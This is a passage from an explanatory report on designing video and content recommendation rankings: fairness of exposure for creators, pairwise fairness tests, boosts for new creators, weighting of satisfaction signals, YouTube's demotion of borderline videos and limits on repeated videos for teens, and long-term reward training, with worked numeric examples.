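Here n is the number of times the platform has shown the item, e is the number of positive responses, α is the initial estimate of the response rate and N is the weight on that estimate. With N = 100, suppose an item from an established account starts at 5% and one from an unknown account at 2%. If each gets five positive responses from its first 100 showings, their estimates become 5% and 3.5%, so the unknown account's item is still behind despite performing equally well. This advantage could arise in practice, because Pinterest has based initial estimates partly on the provider's overall engagement and on data from outside the platform, such as merchants' sales records.

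### Exposure in proportion to merit

Small differences in merit can produce large differences in exposure. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) describes an example in which six people apply for a software job. The three men would suit 80%, 79% and 78% of employers, and the three women 77%, 76% and 75%. Sorting by merit puts all the men first. If attention falls with position at a standard rate, 1/log₂(1 + position), the men receive about 64% of it.

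Singh and Joachims define the exposure of an item i as

exposure(i) = P(i, 1)·v(1) + P(i, 2)·v(2) + …

where P(i, j) is the probability that the system puts the item in position j, and v(j) is the attention that position receives. They then propose that exposure should be proportional to merit. For a video, merit could be the probability that a viewer would find it satisfying.

Suppose videos A and B have predicted satisfaction of 0.80 and 0.78, and the first and second slots receive attention of 1.00 and 0.63.

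| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted satisfaction | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Exposure if A always comes first | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Exposure per unit of merit | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Exposure if A comes first 53% of the time | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Exposure per unit of merit | 1.03 | 1.03 |

The figure of 53% comes from letting A appear first with probability p and setting the two ratios equal:

(0.63 + 0.37p) / 0.80 = (1 − 0.37p) / 0.78

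Total predicted satisfaction, the sum of each video's exposure multiplied by its predicted satisfaction, is 1.291 for the original ranking and 1.288 for the fair one. The fair ranking therefore lowers the total by about 0.3%.

The loss depends on the gap in merit between the two videos and on the definition of fairness. In the next table, A's merit stays at 0.80 while B's falls. The last column shows the loss under a stricter rule that gives both videos equal exposure regardless of merit.

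| Merit of B | How often A comes first under the proportional rule | Cost of proportional exposure | Cost of equal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 53% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.70 | 65% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.60 | 81% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 0.40 | No exact solution | – | 7.0% |
| 0.10 | No exact solution | – | 15.0% |

Proportional exposure never lowers the ranking's value by more than 1.3% in this example, because A's share of the top slot grows with the gap in merit. Once A's merit is more than 1.59 times B's, even always ranking B second gives it more than its proportional share of exposure. Under equal exposure, the loss grows steadily as the gap widens. Singh and Joachims point out that in the extreme case where one group has all the worthwhile items and the other is enormous, giving the groups equal exposure would destroy almost all the ranking's value.

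They also consider making clicks, rather than exposure, proportional to merit. If clicks equal exposure multiplied by merit, then clicks divided by merit equal exposure, so for individual videos this rule amounts to equal exposure and has the same drawback. It still sounds closer to what creators care about, since clicks bring income.

The proportional rule holds only on average over many page views, because each viewer still sees one video above the other. Singh and Joachims suggest always showing the same person the same order to avoid confusing people. The attention values also need checking. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) notes that visually striking items attract more attention than their position predicts, so a creator with a vivid thumbnail may receive more exposure than the formula estimates.

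A team that applies the rule to groups can also miss unfairness within them. A platform could give female creators their full share of exposure as a group by promoting only one of them. Singh and Joachims suggest adding further groups, down to groups of one person if necessary.

### Pairwise fairness at Google

Exposure measures require an estimate of every video's merit. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) instead uses viewers' choices between two items. Pairwise accuracy is the probability that the model ranks an item the viewer clicked above another candidate the viewer did not click. A ranking is fair by this measure if pairwise accuracy is the same for each group of items when comparing clicks that led to similar engagement afterwards. Accounting for later engagement stops clickbait from counting as a success.

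Comparisons between groups matter most. Take three items from group A and three from group B. In one list, the viewer clicks A₁:

A₂, A₃, B₁, **A₁**, B₂, B₃

In another, the viewer clicks B₁:

A₁, A₂, A₃, **B₁**, B₂, B₃

In both lists, the clicked item ranks above two of the other five, so overall accuracy is the same. However, A₁ ranks above two of the three items from group B, while B₁ ranks above none from group A. The second list therefore puts all of group B last, even though the viewer wanted something from it.

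To keep an item's position from biasing the clicks, the Google team chose two candidates at random for a small share of requests and put them in the second and third positions in random order. It then trained the ranking model to reduce

prediction error + |correlation(score gap, group of the clicked item)|

where the score gap is the clicked item's score minus the other item's score. The second term penalises the model if it identifies viewers' choices better for one group than for the other.

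The team tested this on a large recommender, for a sensitive group that made up about 0.2% of items. In comparisons between groups, the original model's accuracy was 35.6% higher for other items than for the group's items. The penalty cut this advantage to 2.6%. Across all comparisons, the advantage fell from 8.3% to 2.5%. The gap narrowed partly because accuracy fell for the other items. The new model also ranked the group's items higher than their click rates alone would justify.

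Predictions that were accurate on average would not have been enough to ensure fairness. Suppose viewers click on 6% of one group's items and 4% of another's, and a model predicts 6% for every item from the first group and 4% for every item from the second. The model is right on average for both groups, but it always ranks the first group's items higher, even for viewers who prefer something from the second.

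Overall engagement did not change noticeably in most of the live tests. This is weak evidence that fairness doesn't reduce engagement, because a group of 0.2% could hardly affect the total. Beutel and colleagues also assumed that candidate generation was fair. If a system never retrieves a group's videos, the final ranking can pass the test even though viewers never see those videos.

The same test can compare groups of viewers. For Welsh speakers, it would show whether the model ranks the available candidates well, which helps distinguish poor ranking from a small catalogue.

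YouTube said in a 2021 post that it began evaluating its models for fairness across protected groups, such as the LGBTQ+ community, in 2017. The post does not specify a measure or give results. Goodrow, who wrote the post, also co-wrote the pairwise paper, but the paper does not identify the platform or the group.

### Experiments with new and small creators

Three large companies have tested ways to give new material more exposure.

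| | Change | Result for creators | Result for viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | One slot reserved for new and little-watched items | Time spent on small creators' items +5.5% | Total time on the platform −0.12% |
| Kwai, 2025 | 200 suitable viewers sought for each new video | Creators posting each day +2.9% after 21 days | Daily users and watch time did not fall |
| Pinterest, 2026 | Corrections at every stage from selection to ranking | Successful content providers +99% in a year | Successful visits attributable to new content rose |

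*Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes the Google experiment, which ran for a month. An ordinary A/B test would have been misleading, because an item that gained popularity through the reserved slot would also have appeared to the control group. The team therefore split both viewers and creators into groups and showed each group of viewers items only from its own group of creators. With the reserved slot, 7.2% more items reached 1,000 showings a day. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which more items also succeeded over three months, not counting responses they received in the reserved slots.

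*Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for Kuaishou's app Kwai that starts with a new video and looks for people likely to respond to it, whereas recommenders usually start with a person and look for videos. It gives likes and comments more weight than the ordinary ranking does, because creators can see them but cannot see watch time. It also divides each person's predicted responses by their usual response rate, so that someone who likes everything doesn't rank as the best match for every video.

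People matched with videos in this way might not open the app. Predicting who would visit the next day raised the share of matched people who did from 49% to 82%. A limit of ten matched videos per person was also needed, because without it some people were assigned more than 10,000.

The new system received 2% of total exposure. Its first version raised the number of new videos reaching 1,000 showings by 11.7%, compared with a system that already favoured videos with little exposure. Four later improvements brought further gains, and the five gains compounded come to about 26%. Since the system was designed to find only 200 viewers for each video, the ordinary ranking must have supplied most of the extra exposure. This suggests that many videos were appealing but had lacked an initial audience.

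Pinterest gave new items a temporary bonus in the scoring formula:

bonus = α / √(1 + β × showings)

If β is 0.01, the bonus falls to half its starting value after 300 showings and to a fifth after 2,400. The engineers also hid some past engagement data from the model during training, which forced it to rely more on the content. These measures, together with changes to candidate generation, helped raise exposure for new items by 350%.

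To check whether viewers benefited, Pinterest kept new items away from a holdout group and removed an equal number of random items from everyone else's pool. Between 2024 and 2025, the gain in successful visits from new items grew by 24% in North America and 49% elsewhere. The 99% rise in successful providers is weaker evidence because it compares two years rather than two randomly chosen groups.

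More exposure for new videos may still favour established creators. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) reports a live test of a ranking designed to serve niche groups of viewers. Videos less than two hours old were shown 3.7% more often. The number of creators active each day rose by 0.17% among those with more than 1,000 followers, but by only 0.06% among the rest. A platform that wants to help small creators should therefore report results by creator size as well as by the age of the video.

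Timing may matter too. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which showing items for comparison in planned pairs made outcomes fairer without reducing user satisfaction. The method worked well on a young platform but became less effective as existing bias grew stronger.

None of this implies that every creator should receive an audience. *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platform* (2026) argues that favouring small creators indiscriminately is inefficient and that support should go to those above a threshold of ability. It measures success by the platform's revenue, so its argument alone does not settle what is fair. However, *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the viewers' side. In its model, the best allocation for viewers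 gives the most able creators the whole audience and leaves the weakest inactive. Giving every creator a fair trial is therefore easier to defend than giving each a fixed share of views.

### Fast re-ranking at Columbia

A platform may want each page to meet several fairness and variety requirements at once, but finding the best order is slow. People notice delays of about 100 milliseconds, and sending data to and from the viewer leaves only about 50 milliseconds for the calculation. Marketing researcher Yegor Tkachenko writes in an article for Columbia Business School that conventional methods can take minutes.

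Tkachenko, Dhaouadi and Jedidi (2022), in *Scaling up Ranking under Constraints for Live Recommendations*, do the slow part in advance. In their method, each requirement adds a boost to the score:

adjusted score = u + λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂ + …

Here u is the predicted value of a video to the viewer, and aₖ is 1 if the video belongs to category k and 0 otherwise. The boost λₖ is just large enough to meet the requirement for that category. For example, if new creators need a boost of 0.05, a newcomer's video with a score of 0.74 rises to 0.79 and ranks above an established creator's video at 0.78.

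The researchers calculate the best boosts for a sample of viewers ahead of time. When someone else opens the app, the system estimates their boosts from those of the ten most similar people in the sample, adds them to the videos' scores and sorts the list. A team can also use the boosts to see how much each requirement changes the ranking, since videos in a category with a large boost would otherwise rank far lower.

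The researchers tested the method on film ratings and news articles. One film test required that four subjects, including racial issues and freedom of speech, each receive at least 10% of the exposure in a list of 50. The method met the requirements almost as often as the full calculation, lost little predicted value and ranked 1,000 items within 50 milliseconds. Giving everyone the same average boosts worked less well for films.

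These were offline tests with 250 film viewers and only six news readers, so they show that the calculation is fast enough but not how people would react. The method also applies its requirements to each viewer separately, but a creator's total exposure depends on all viewers. A platform could therefore give a creator a fair total by showing their videos mainly to people who want them, without a quota on every page.

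*Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of methods, reports that building fairness into training usually reduces accuracy less than correcting a finished ranking does. But re-ranking is easier to change, and a team can see exactly which fairness requirements it has set.

### When the measure of merit is biased

Proportional exposure is only as fair as its estimates of merit. Suppose two videos would each satisfy 80% of viewers, but the model predicts 60% for the newcomer's video because it has little data on it. With the attention values used earlier, the proportional rule would put the established video first 81% of the time and give it a third more exposure, yet the platform's own fairness report would show a perfect result.

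Random trials can correct this kind of error by supplying the missing data, but they cannot correct prejudice among viewers. If some people reject a video because of the presenter's accent, their clicks and survey answers will both reflect that prejudice, however fairly the platform collects them. Singh and Joachims raise the same problem in the example of the job applicants, where the three-point difference could come entirely from 3% of employers being biased against women.

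A team therefore has to decide whether viewers' prejudice against a creator should lower that creator's merit. Satisfying such prejudices may raise total satisfaction, but Milano and colleagues classify unfair treatment as a violation of rights rather than a loss of utility. On that view, a small gain for viewers would not justify treating creators unfairly. A designer could set a minimum level of exposure for the affected group, accept the measured loss of viewer satisfaction and explain the reason publicly.

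### When fairness overrides a request

A viewer who searches for one creator's latest video should get it, whatever that creator's share of exposure. Even milder corrections to exposure can interfere with viewers' requests. When Pinterest's engineers tried to make their models score new and old items more alike, the change worked for recommendations, but a strong version made search results noticeably less relevant. They used a weaker version for search and tied the bonus for new items to how well each item matched the query.

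Fairness rules fit better where the viewer hasn't asked for anything specific, such as on a homepage. Even there, a viewer who has asked for fewer videos on a subject should not receive more of them to fill a quota. The burden on each viewer can also be small. At Kwai's share of 2%, someone who watches 50 videos would see about one chosen for its creator's benefit, and they might enjoy it.

### Private group labels

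To check whether a ranking treats gay creators fairly, a platform has to know which creators are gay. Many have good reasons not to say, and guessing from their videos would be intrusive and often wrong. A leaked list could put people in danger in some countries.

Re-ranking by group requires a group label for every video it might move, while the pairwise method needs labels only for a sample during training and testing. Beutel and colleagues chose the pairwise method partly because they knew the group of only a small percentage of items. A platform could ask creators to volunteer their group, store the answers separately from the ranking system and publish only totals. Creators who volunteer may differ from those who don't answer, so good results for volunteers would not prove that the ranking treats everyone in the group fairly.

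Labelling videos by subject is less intrusive, since a video about coming out is public even though its creator's private life may not be. But these labels measure fairness to subjects rather than to creators. A ranking could treat videos about gay life fairly and still place a gay creator's cooking videos too low.

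## Building the aims into the ranking

A satisfaction model or a fairness measure affects viewers only when engineers use it to rank videos. They can do this in five main ways.

| Method | What it needs | What it costs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New term in the scoring formula | A prediction for every candidate video, and a weight | Some of whatever the formula favoured before | The team can say how much the aim is worth |
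| Constraint | A minimum, and a way to estimate the result before launch | An amount that changes as the minimum becomes harder to meet | Results below some level are unacceptable |
| Demotion of a class of videos | A definition, human raters and a classifier | Lost audience for creators whose videos are wrongly flagged | Viewers may not notice the harm |
| Re-ranking for variety | A measure of how alike two videos are | More computing, and lower places for some high-scoring videos | The problem lies in the combination of videos |
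| Training for long-term reward | Records of what viewers did over days or weeks | Slow experiments and a model that is hard to inspect | The benefit comes later and the team can measure it |

Suppose the system has three candidate videos for the top of a viewer's homepage. It predicts how long she would watch each one and how likely she would be to rate it four or five stars.

| | Video A | Video B | Video C |
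|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted minutes | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Chance of a high rating | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Minutes × chance | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

### Adding a term to the scoring formula

Ranking by minutes gives the order A, B, C. Multiplying minutes by the rating chance, as in the simple version of valued watch time, gives B, C, A. This product implicitly gives the two factors equal weight, since a 10% rise in either one raises the score by the same amount. Multiplying minutes by the square root of the rating chance instead would give B, A, C.

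Adding the two predictions makes the choice easier to see:

score = minutes + w × rating chance

With w = 10, a rise of 0.1 in the rating chance is worth one minute of watching. A and B tie when 8 + 0.35w = 6 + 0.70w, which gives w = 2/0.35, or about 5.7. The other pairs tie at w = 8.9 and w = 20.

| Weight w | Order |
|---|---|
| Below 5.7 | A, B, C |
| 5.7 to 8.9 | B, A, C |
| 8.9 to 20 | B, C, A |
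| Above 20 | C, B, A |

A company could truthfully announce that its formula includes satisfaction, set w to 5 and still show this viewer the same order as before. Across millions of viewers, a weight of 5 would change the order of some videos with closer scores, but outsiders cannot judge the size of the effect just from knowing that the formula includes satisfaction.

Once a prediction exists, the easiest method is usually to add it to the ranking formula as a new term. Meta adds its predicted survey answers to what it calls the "final value formula", alongside its existing predictions. Engineers can remove such a term by setting its weight to zero. In the example, any weight between 5.7 and 20 replaces an eight-minute video with a six-minute one in first place, a loss of two predicted minutes.

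### Constraints and trade-off curves

With a constraint, the team sets the result it requires and lets the system find the weight. Suppose the first video must have an average rating chance of at least 0.6 over many visits like this one. The platform can show A on a share p of visits and B on the rest:

0.35p + 0.70(1 − p) = 0.6

This gives p = 0.29, so the platform shows A 29% of the time and B 71%, for an average of 6.6 minutes. A mix of A and C could also reach 0.6 but would average only 5.8 minutes.

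Repeating the calculation for other minimums gives the trade-off curve, which is the most watching available at each level of satisfaction.

| Required average rating chance | Best mix | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | All A | 8.0 |
| 0.50 | 57% A, 43% B | 7.1 |
| 0.60 | 29% A, 71% B | 6.6 |
| 0.70 | All B | 6.0 |
| 0.75 | 50% B, 50% C | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | All C | 4.0 |

A ranking below this curve is wasteful, because the platform could raise one quantity without lowering the other. Points on the curve are Pareto efficient. *Personalized Approximate Pareto-Efficient Recommendation* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines this as meaning that no objective can improve without hurting another. The curve does not show which of the efficient points is best.

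Its slope shows how many minutes are lost per unit of satisfaction gained. Moving from A to B loses 2 minutes and raises the rating chance by 0.35, a rate of 5.7 minutes per unit. Moving from B to C loses another 2 minutes but raises the chance by only 0.10, a rate of 20 minutes per unit. These rates equal the weights at which A and B, and then B and C, change places. At w = 5.7, A and B both score 10 and C scores 8.6, so the formula gives every mix of A and B the same score. The constraint then determines which mix the platform uses.

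Weights and constraints are two ways of making the same choice. Each weight produces some level of satisfaction, and requiring a particular level implies a weight that would produce it. The boosts that Tkachenko and colleagues calculated for exposure requirements are implied weights of this kind.

The two methods behave differently when the system changes. Suppose engineers improve the watch-time model and it now predicts 10 minutes for A. With a fixed weight of 7, A's score rises to 12.5 against 10.9 for B, so A takes first place and the rating chance of the top video halves, although nobody decided to care less about satisfaction. A constraint of 0.6 would keep the mix at 29% A and 71% B, but the watch time given up per unit of rating chance would double to 11.4 minutes. A team that uses a constraint should report this figure internally, since otherwise nobody may notice how much watch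 time the minimum now sacrifices.

An acceptable average can also include poor recommendations. In the example, 29% of visits start with a video that the viewer would probably not rate highly. Requiring every top video to have at least a 0.6 chance of a high rating would exclude A altogether and lose another 0.6 minutes.

It also matters which quantity is the objective and which is the constraint. A platform could maximise ratings while requiring an average of seven minutes, which would give equal shares of A and B and a rating chance of 0.53. This is another point on the same curve. But if better videos arrive later, a platform that maximises minutes will use the improvement to increase watching and leave satisfaction at its minimum, while one that maximises satisfaction will do the reverse. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022) describes a live system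 with watch time as the main goal and viewers' interactions with videos as the secondary one, whereas Wu and colleagues made satisfaction the primary objective at YouTube.

### How YouTube keeps its constraints in force

Fixed weights caused this kind of drift at YouTube. Wu and colleagues report that one change to the model's structure moved a secondary objective by 13.15%. When the system updated its weights to satisfy constraints, the same change moved it by 1.46%.

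Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe a later YouTube method that searches for the smallest weights that satisfy every guardrail. The system collects viewers' responses to random pairs of videos, as Beutel and colleagues did for their fairness test. Engineers can then test any set of weights without running a new experiment, by finding which video in each pair would score higher and averaging the responses to those videos. If raising a weight from 5 to 6 changes the higher-scoring video from A to B, and only B received a high rating, the estimated rate of high ratings rises.

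The system repeats the search regularly, for example daily. If the ranking already satisfies a guardrail, that guardrail's weight becomes zero. Each experimental version of the ranking also gets its own weights, so an engineer cannot make a new model look better by letting a protected measure fall.

To test the method, the team made a change to a model that it knew would reduce one protected measure. The measure fell by 13.4% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with automatic weights. The method therefore prevented most of the fall, but what remained was still larger than the 0.8% change typically caused by routine retraining. Across 100 earlier A/B tests, the estimates from random pairs had a correlation of 0.82 with the changes in the live system. That is accurate enough to choose weights, but a team would still need a live test before relying on them. The paper describes the measure only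 as "a video property", so the result is evidence that YouTube can hold a chosen measure steady, but it doesn't show whether that measure reflects an ethical aim.

### Choosing weights for imperfect signals

The rating prediction is based on a few survey answers and the prediction of minutes watched on billions of views, but the example treats them as equally reliable. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, analyse how to weight behavioural signals that differ in three respects. Value-faithfulness is how well a behaviour distinguishes items the viewer values more from those she values less. Noise is the error in predicting the behaviour. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for creators to inflate the behaviour without improving the item.

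Their model has one viewer and two creators, one of whom makes the better item. The viewer benefits when that item ranks first. The best weight for her on behaviour j is proportional to

Fⱼ / σⱼ²

where Fⱼ is the expected gap between the two items in that behaviour, and σⱼ² is the variance of the prediction error.

Suppose the predicted chance of a high rating differs by 0.4 between the two items, with an error variance of 0.16. The predicted chance of a like differs by only 0.2, but its error variance is 0.04 because likes are plentiful. The weights are then 0.4/0.16 = 2.5 for the rating and 0.2/0.04 = 5 for the like, so the like gets twice the weight although it is half as faithful.

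| Weighting | How often the better item ranks first |
|---|---|
| Either signal alone | 76% |
| Both, weighted by faithfulness only | 80% |
| Both, weighted by faithfulness and noise | 84% |

A platform can still reduce its reliance on likes by collecting more survey answers. If it collected enough to halve the error variance of the rating prediction, the two weights would be equal. The formula therefore also helps a team decide whether more survey answers are worth paying for.

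In the model, both creators put the same effort into inflating their numbers, so their efforts cancel out and the viewer sees the same order as she would without manipulation. The ranking weights that are best for her therefore don't depend on manipulation. The creators still waste their effort, and they do better when the platform favours signals that are hard to inflate.

Designers should be careful in applying the part of this result about viewers, because it assumes that manipulation is equally burdensome for both creators and leaves the item's value unchanged. On a video platform, some creators are more willing than others to use misleading titles, and viewers who click on one lose time. Both are reasons to reduce the weight on clicks for viewers' sake as well.

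A poorly chosen weight can make a ranking promote harmful content. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, for example, it gave each one, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. According to leaked internal documents that Milli and colleagues cite, the weight on anger led to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. The documents also describe European political parties that felt the ranking had forced them to make their messages more negative.

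Milli and colleagues tested their formula on data about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They treated a "love" reaction as the sign of value and measured the faithfulness of every other reaction by its correlation with "love". They used each month's weights to rank the following month's most viewed links in 2017. Their weights produced more value than Facebook's and more than weights based on faithfulness alone. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better-quality sites.

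The gain in value depends on the assumption about "love", which the researchers used both to set the weights and to score the result. The improvements in accuracy and quality are more persuasive, because fact-checkers and experts supplied those measures independently. However, the researchers ranked the links retrospectively, using the same order for everyone, and no user saw the new ranking.

A video platform could use survey ratings in place of "love" as its anchor. Stray and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Milli and others used Twitter's "see less often" button as the anchor. They treated a press as a definite sign of negative value and inferred from it the value of likes, shares and other common actions.

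### When one weight serves every viewer

Even a well-chosen weight is a compromise between people. For example, the system might make the same predictions about videos A, B and C for three viewers who want different things. The first plays videos while cooking and mostly wants them to last. The third has little free time and wants to spend it well. The second is in between. The table gives each viewer's ideal weight and what she loses, in minutes of her own watching, when the platform puts a different video first than her weight would.

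| | Own weight | Best video | Loss if the platform ranks by minutes | Loss if the platform uses w = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First viewer | 3 | A | 0 | 0.95 |
| Second viewer | 7 | B | 0.45 | 0 |
| Third viewer | 25 | C | 7.25 | 0.50 |

Changing from minutes to a weight of 7 helps the third viewer a great deal and the second a little, but leaves the first worse off. The total loss falls from 7.7 to 1.45, but adding the losses assumes that a minute matters equally to all three viewers. The creator of A also loses the top place on all three homepages.

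Viewers who rarely answer surveys face another disadvantage because the model has less data on them and so predicts their ratings less accurately. By Milli and colleagues' formula, the rating term should have a smaller weight for these viewers than for people who answer often. A single weight for everyone gives too much influence to the less accurate predictions for the first group or too little to the good predictions for the second.

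Average constraints can be unfair in the same way. A platform could reach an average rating chance of 0.6 by showing B to the same 71% of viewers every day and A to the other 29%. Setting the minimum separately for each language or age group would reveal some of these cases, but not differences within a group.

The alternative is to vary the weights by user. Xie and colleagues at WeChat, part of the Chinese company Tencent, proposed finding a different balance of objectives for each person. YouTube says, for example, that if someone shares every video, including ones they rate one or two stars, its system learns to discount their shares. The system can learn what a person's shares mean from their behaviour and ratings. It is harder to find out how much watch time a viewer would give up for better videos, and letting her set this herself is safer than inferring it from what she watches.

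### YouTube's demotion of borderline and tabloid videos

A platform cannot use ratings to detect a false video that viewers enjoy and believe, like the one about herbal tea. It can instead define a class of such videos and lower their scores regardless of the other predictions.

YouTube began restricting recommendations in this way in 2011, when it built classifiers to find racy or violent videos and stopped recommending them. In 2015 its staff noticed sensational tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and demoted them. Over two and a half months, watch time rose by 0.5% compared with having no limits. The system had presumably put the videos on homepages because it expected people to watch them, so the rise suggests that the videos reduced other viewing, perhaps by annoying people. YouTube does not explain the cause or say whether it compared randomly assigned groups.

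In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would reduce recommendations of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and of harmful misinformation. Its examples included fake miracle cures and false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The company expected the change to affect less than 1% of the videos on the site, and those videos remained available to watch.

YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* describes a process that began with outside evaluators around the world, who followed published guidelines. Each video they assessed received up to nine opinions, and doctors gave guidance on videos about medical treatments. The evaluators considered, among other things, whether a video was inaccurate, misleading, insensitive or intolerant, and whether it could cause harm. YouTube combined their answers into a score and trained a classifier to reproduce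 their consensus. The classifier could then review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day, and the recommender demoted videos the classifier marked as borderline. YouTube used a separate score for authoritativeness to raise trusted sources on news and information.

By autumn 2019, YouTube had made more than 30 changes. It reported an average 70% drop in the time US viewers spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. By March 2021, YouTube had extended the demotion to every market where it operated. It aimed to keep views of borderline videos that came from recommendations below 0.5% of all views.

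The 70% figure compares the 28 days to 14 October 2019 with the period when the work began in January. Some of the fall could therefore reflect changes in the news or in what people uploaded, although a fall this large would be hard to explain without the demotion. The figure also covers only viewing that came from recommendations from unfamiliar channels. If these had supplied 40% of borderline viewing, a 70% cut would have reduced the total by 28%, assuming that nobody went looking for the videos elsewhere. YouTube also used its own definition to decide which videos counted, so the figure excludes any harmful videos that the process missed. Popular Science's *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* noted that there was little public evidence for the company's claims about its 2019 changes.

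The commercial cost was probably small. Borderline videos made up a fraction of 1% of American viewing, a smaller share than meditation videos. YouTube's rules already barred many borderline videos from carrying advertisements, and many advertisers chose to avoid the rest.

Creators whose videos are wrongly classified can lose much more. Suppose 1% of videos are borderline, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the others. Out of 100,000 videos, it would flag 900 correctly and 1,980 wrongly, so more than two-thirds of the demoted videos would not be borderline. Taking nine opinions on each training video reduces the influence of a careless rater, but it does not correct a prejudice that most raters share. A platform can limit the damage by demoting doubtful cases only slightly, telling creators about the demotion and having people review appeals. It should also publish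 how often the classifier is wrong, which YouTube's accounts of the system do not report.

### Limits on repeated videos

Some kinds of video are harmless to watch once but may be harmful in large numbers. A demotion that ignores how many similar videos a user has already seen would either hide a single acceptable fitness video or allow a hundred of them.

In autumn 2023, YouTube began limiting how often it recommended certain kinds of video to teenagers. According to YouTube's *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and pre-teens*, a committee of independent experts in child development, children's media and related fields chose the categories. The first three were videos that compare physical features and idealise some body types, videos that idealise particular fitness levels or weights, and videos that show intimidation or fights without contact. YouTube later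 applied the limits to teenagers worldwide, then added videos with unrealistic financial advice, videos that portray delinquency, and videos that show teenagers as cruel or encourage them to ridicule others.

YouTube limits repeated recommendations of these videos because teenagers are more likely than adults to form negative beliefs about themselves after seeing repeated messages about ideal standards. Limits therefore suit the problem better than a ban, since the committee also considered it healthy for teenagers to explore their own interests. But YouTube has not published how many videos count as repetition or over what period, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the limits are. It also has not published whether any teenager felt better as a result.

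The period a limit covers is especially important. If a platform allows one video about body weight on each page of ten, a teenager who scrolls through 200 videos in a day could still see 20 such videos. The system therefore has to count across pages and visits, for example by lowering the score of each further video on the topic according to how many the viewer has seen that week.

The team also needs a measure that detects heavy exposure among a few people. If nine viewers have feeds with 1% sensitive videos and the tenth viewer's feed has 41%, the average is 5%, the same as if all ten feeds had 5%. Stray and colleagues describe a method by Singh and others that penalises the average share among the most exposed viewers. For the most exposed 10% of viewers, that share would be 41% in the first case and 5% in the second. The method reduced unhealthy recommendations both for the worst-affected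 users and on average.

### Re-ranking for variety

Repetition can make a page worse even when the subject is harmless. Suppose the platform uses w = 7, so that A scores 10.5, C scores 9.6, and B and a near-copy of B both score 10.9. Sorting by score puts B and its copy in the first two places, although someone who has just watched B has little use for the copy.

A re-ranking step can fill the page one place at a time and subtract points from any video that resembles one already chosen. With a penalty of 2 points, the copy's score falls to 8.9 and the order becomes B, A, C, copy. Filling places in turn may miss the best possible page, but checking every page is impractical because ten videos can be chosen from 300 candidates and arranged in about 5 × 10²⁴ ways.

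The size of the penalty is another weight, so the arguments about trade-off curves apply to it too. According to Stray and colleagues, more variety usually raises satisfaction and engagement up to a point. A team should therefore try several penalties and stop when satisfaction no longer rises, unless it wants more variety for another reason, such as exposure to different political views.

Re-ranking cannot add variety if the candidates are all alike. *NEXT* (2026) describes a short-video platform with about 100 million users, where a model that interprets video and language suggested logical follow-ups to what a viewer had watched. Adding these suggestions to the existing candidates increased watch time and the number of distinct videos shown by about 0.5% each, with no significant rise in negative feedback. This suggests that adding better candidates can widen the selection without reducing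 engagement. However, the count of distinct videos covers the whole platform, so individual viewers may not have seen a wider range of subjects.

### Training for long-term reward

The other methods rank videos by what they are expected to do now. Reinforcement learning can instead train a system on everything that follows a recommendation, including whether the viewer returns. If each visit brings m minutes and leads to another visit with probability p, the expected total is

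m / (1 − p)

If viewers return with probability 0.70 after A, 0.80 after B and 0.82 after C, and see the same kind of video each time, the totals are 26.7, 30 and 22.2 minutes. B therefore ranks first without any rating term. But if A is habit-forming and viewers return with probability 0.80 despite regretting it, its total rises to 40 minutes and it ranks first again. If the reward counted only highly rated minutes, the totals would be 14, 21 and 17.8, and B would still rank first. A longer horizon therefore helps with harms that make viewers leave, but it can worsen the harm from habit-forming videos that viewers regret watching.

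The stated aims of these systems need checking against their rewards. YouTube's early experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) openly maximised total expected engagement over a limited number of days. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) has satisfaction in its title, but its reward adds up watching, likes, comments and similar behaviour, weighted by how each relates to future time in the app. *RecoMind* (2025) covers satisfaction within a single session. In a test with 40 million users, it raised "long watches" by 15.81%, but ten seconds was enough to count as long. It also raised saved videos by 3.69%, which is somewhat better evidence that people valued what they saw.

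Wu and colleagues' system at YouTube is closer to an ethical objective because its main reward is viewers' satisfaction with what they watch. A refinement that accounted for the chance that a viewer would leave the page raised the satisfaction metric by 0.66%. The system learns from the past few days of viewing, so "long-term" here does not mean months. Engineers also usually discount later rewards. If each day's delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, satisfaction a month from now counts only 4% as much as satisfaction today.

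Gains in retention tend to be tiny. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a test on a fifth of the users of Kuaishou's short-video feed. Watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The paper says a gain of this size means millions more active users, but 0.021% of Kuaishou's 400 million daily users is about 84,000.

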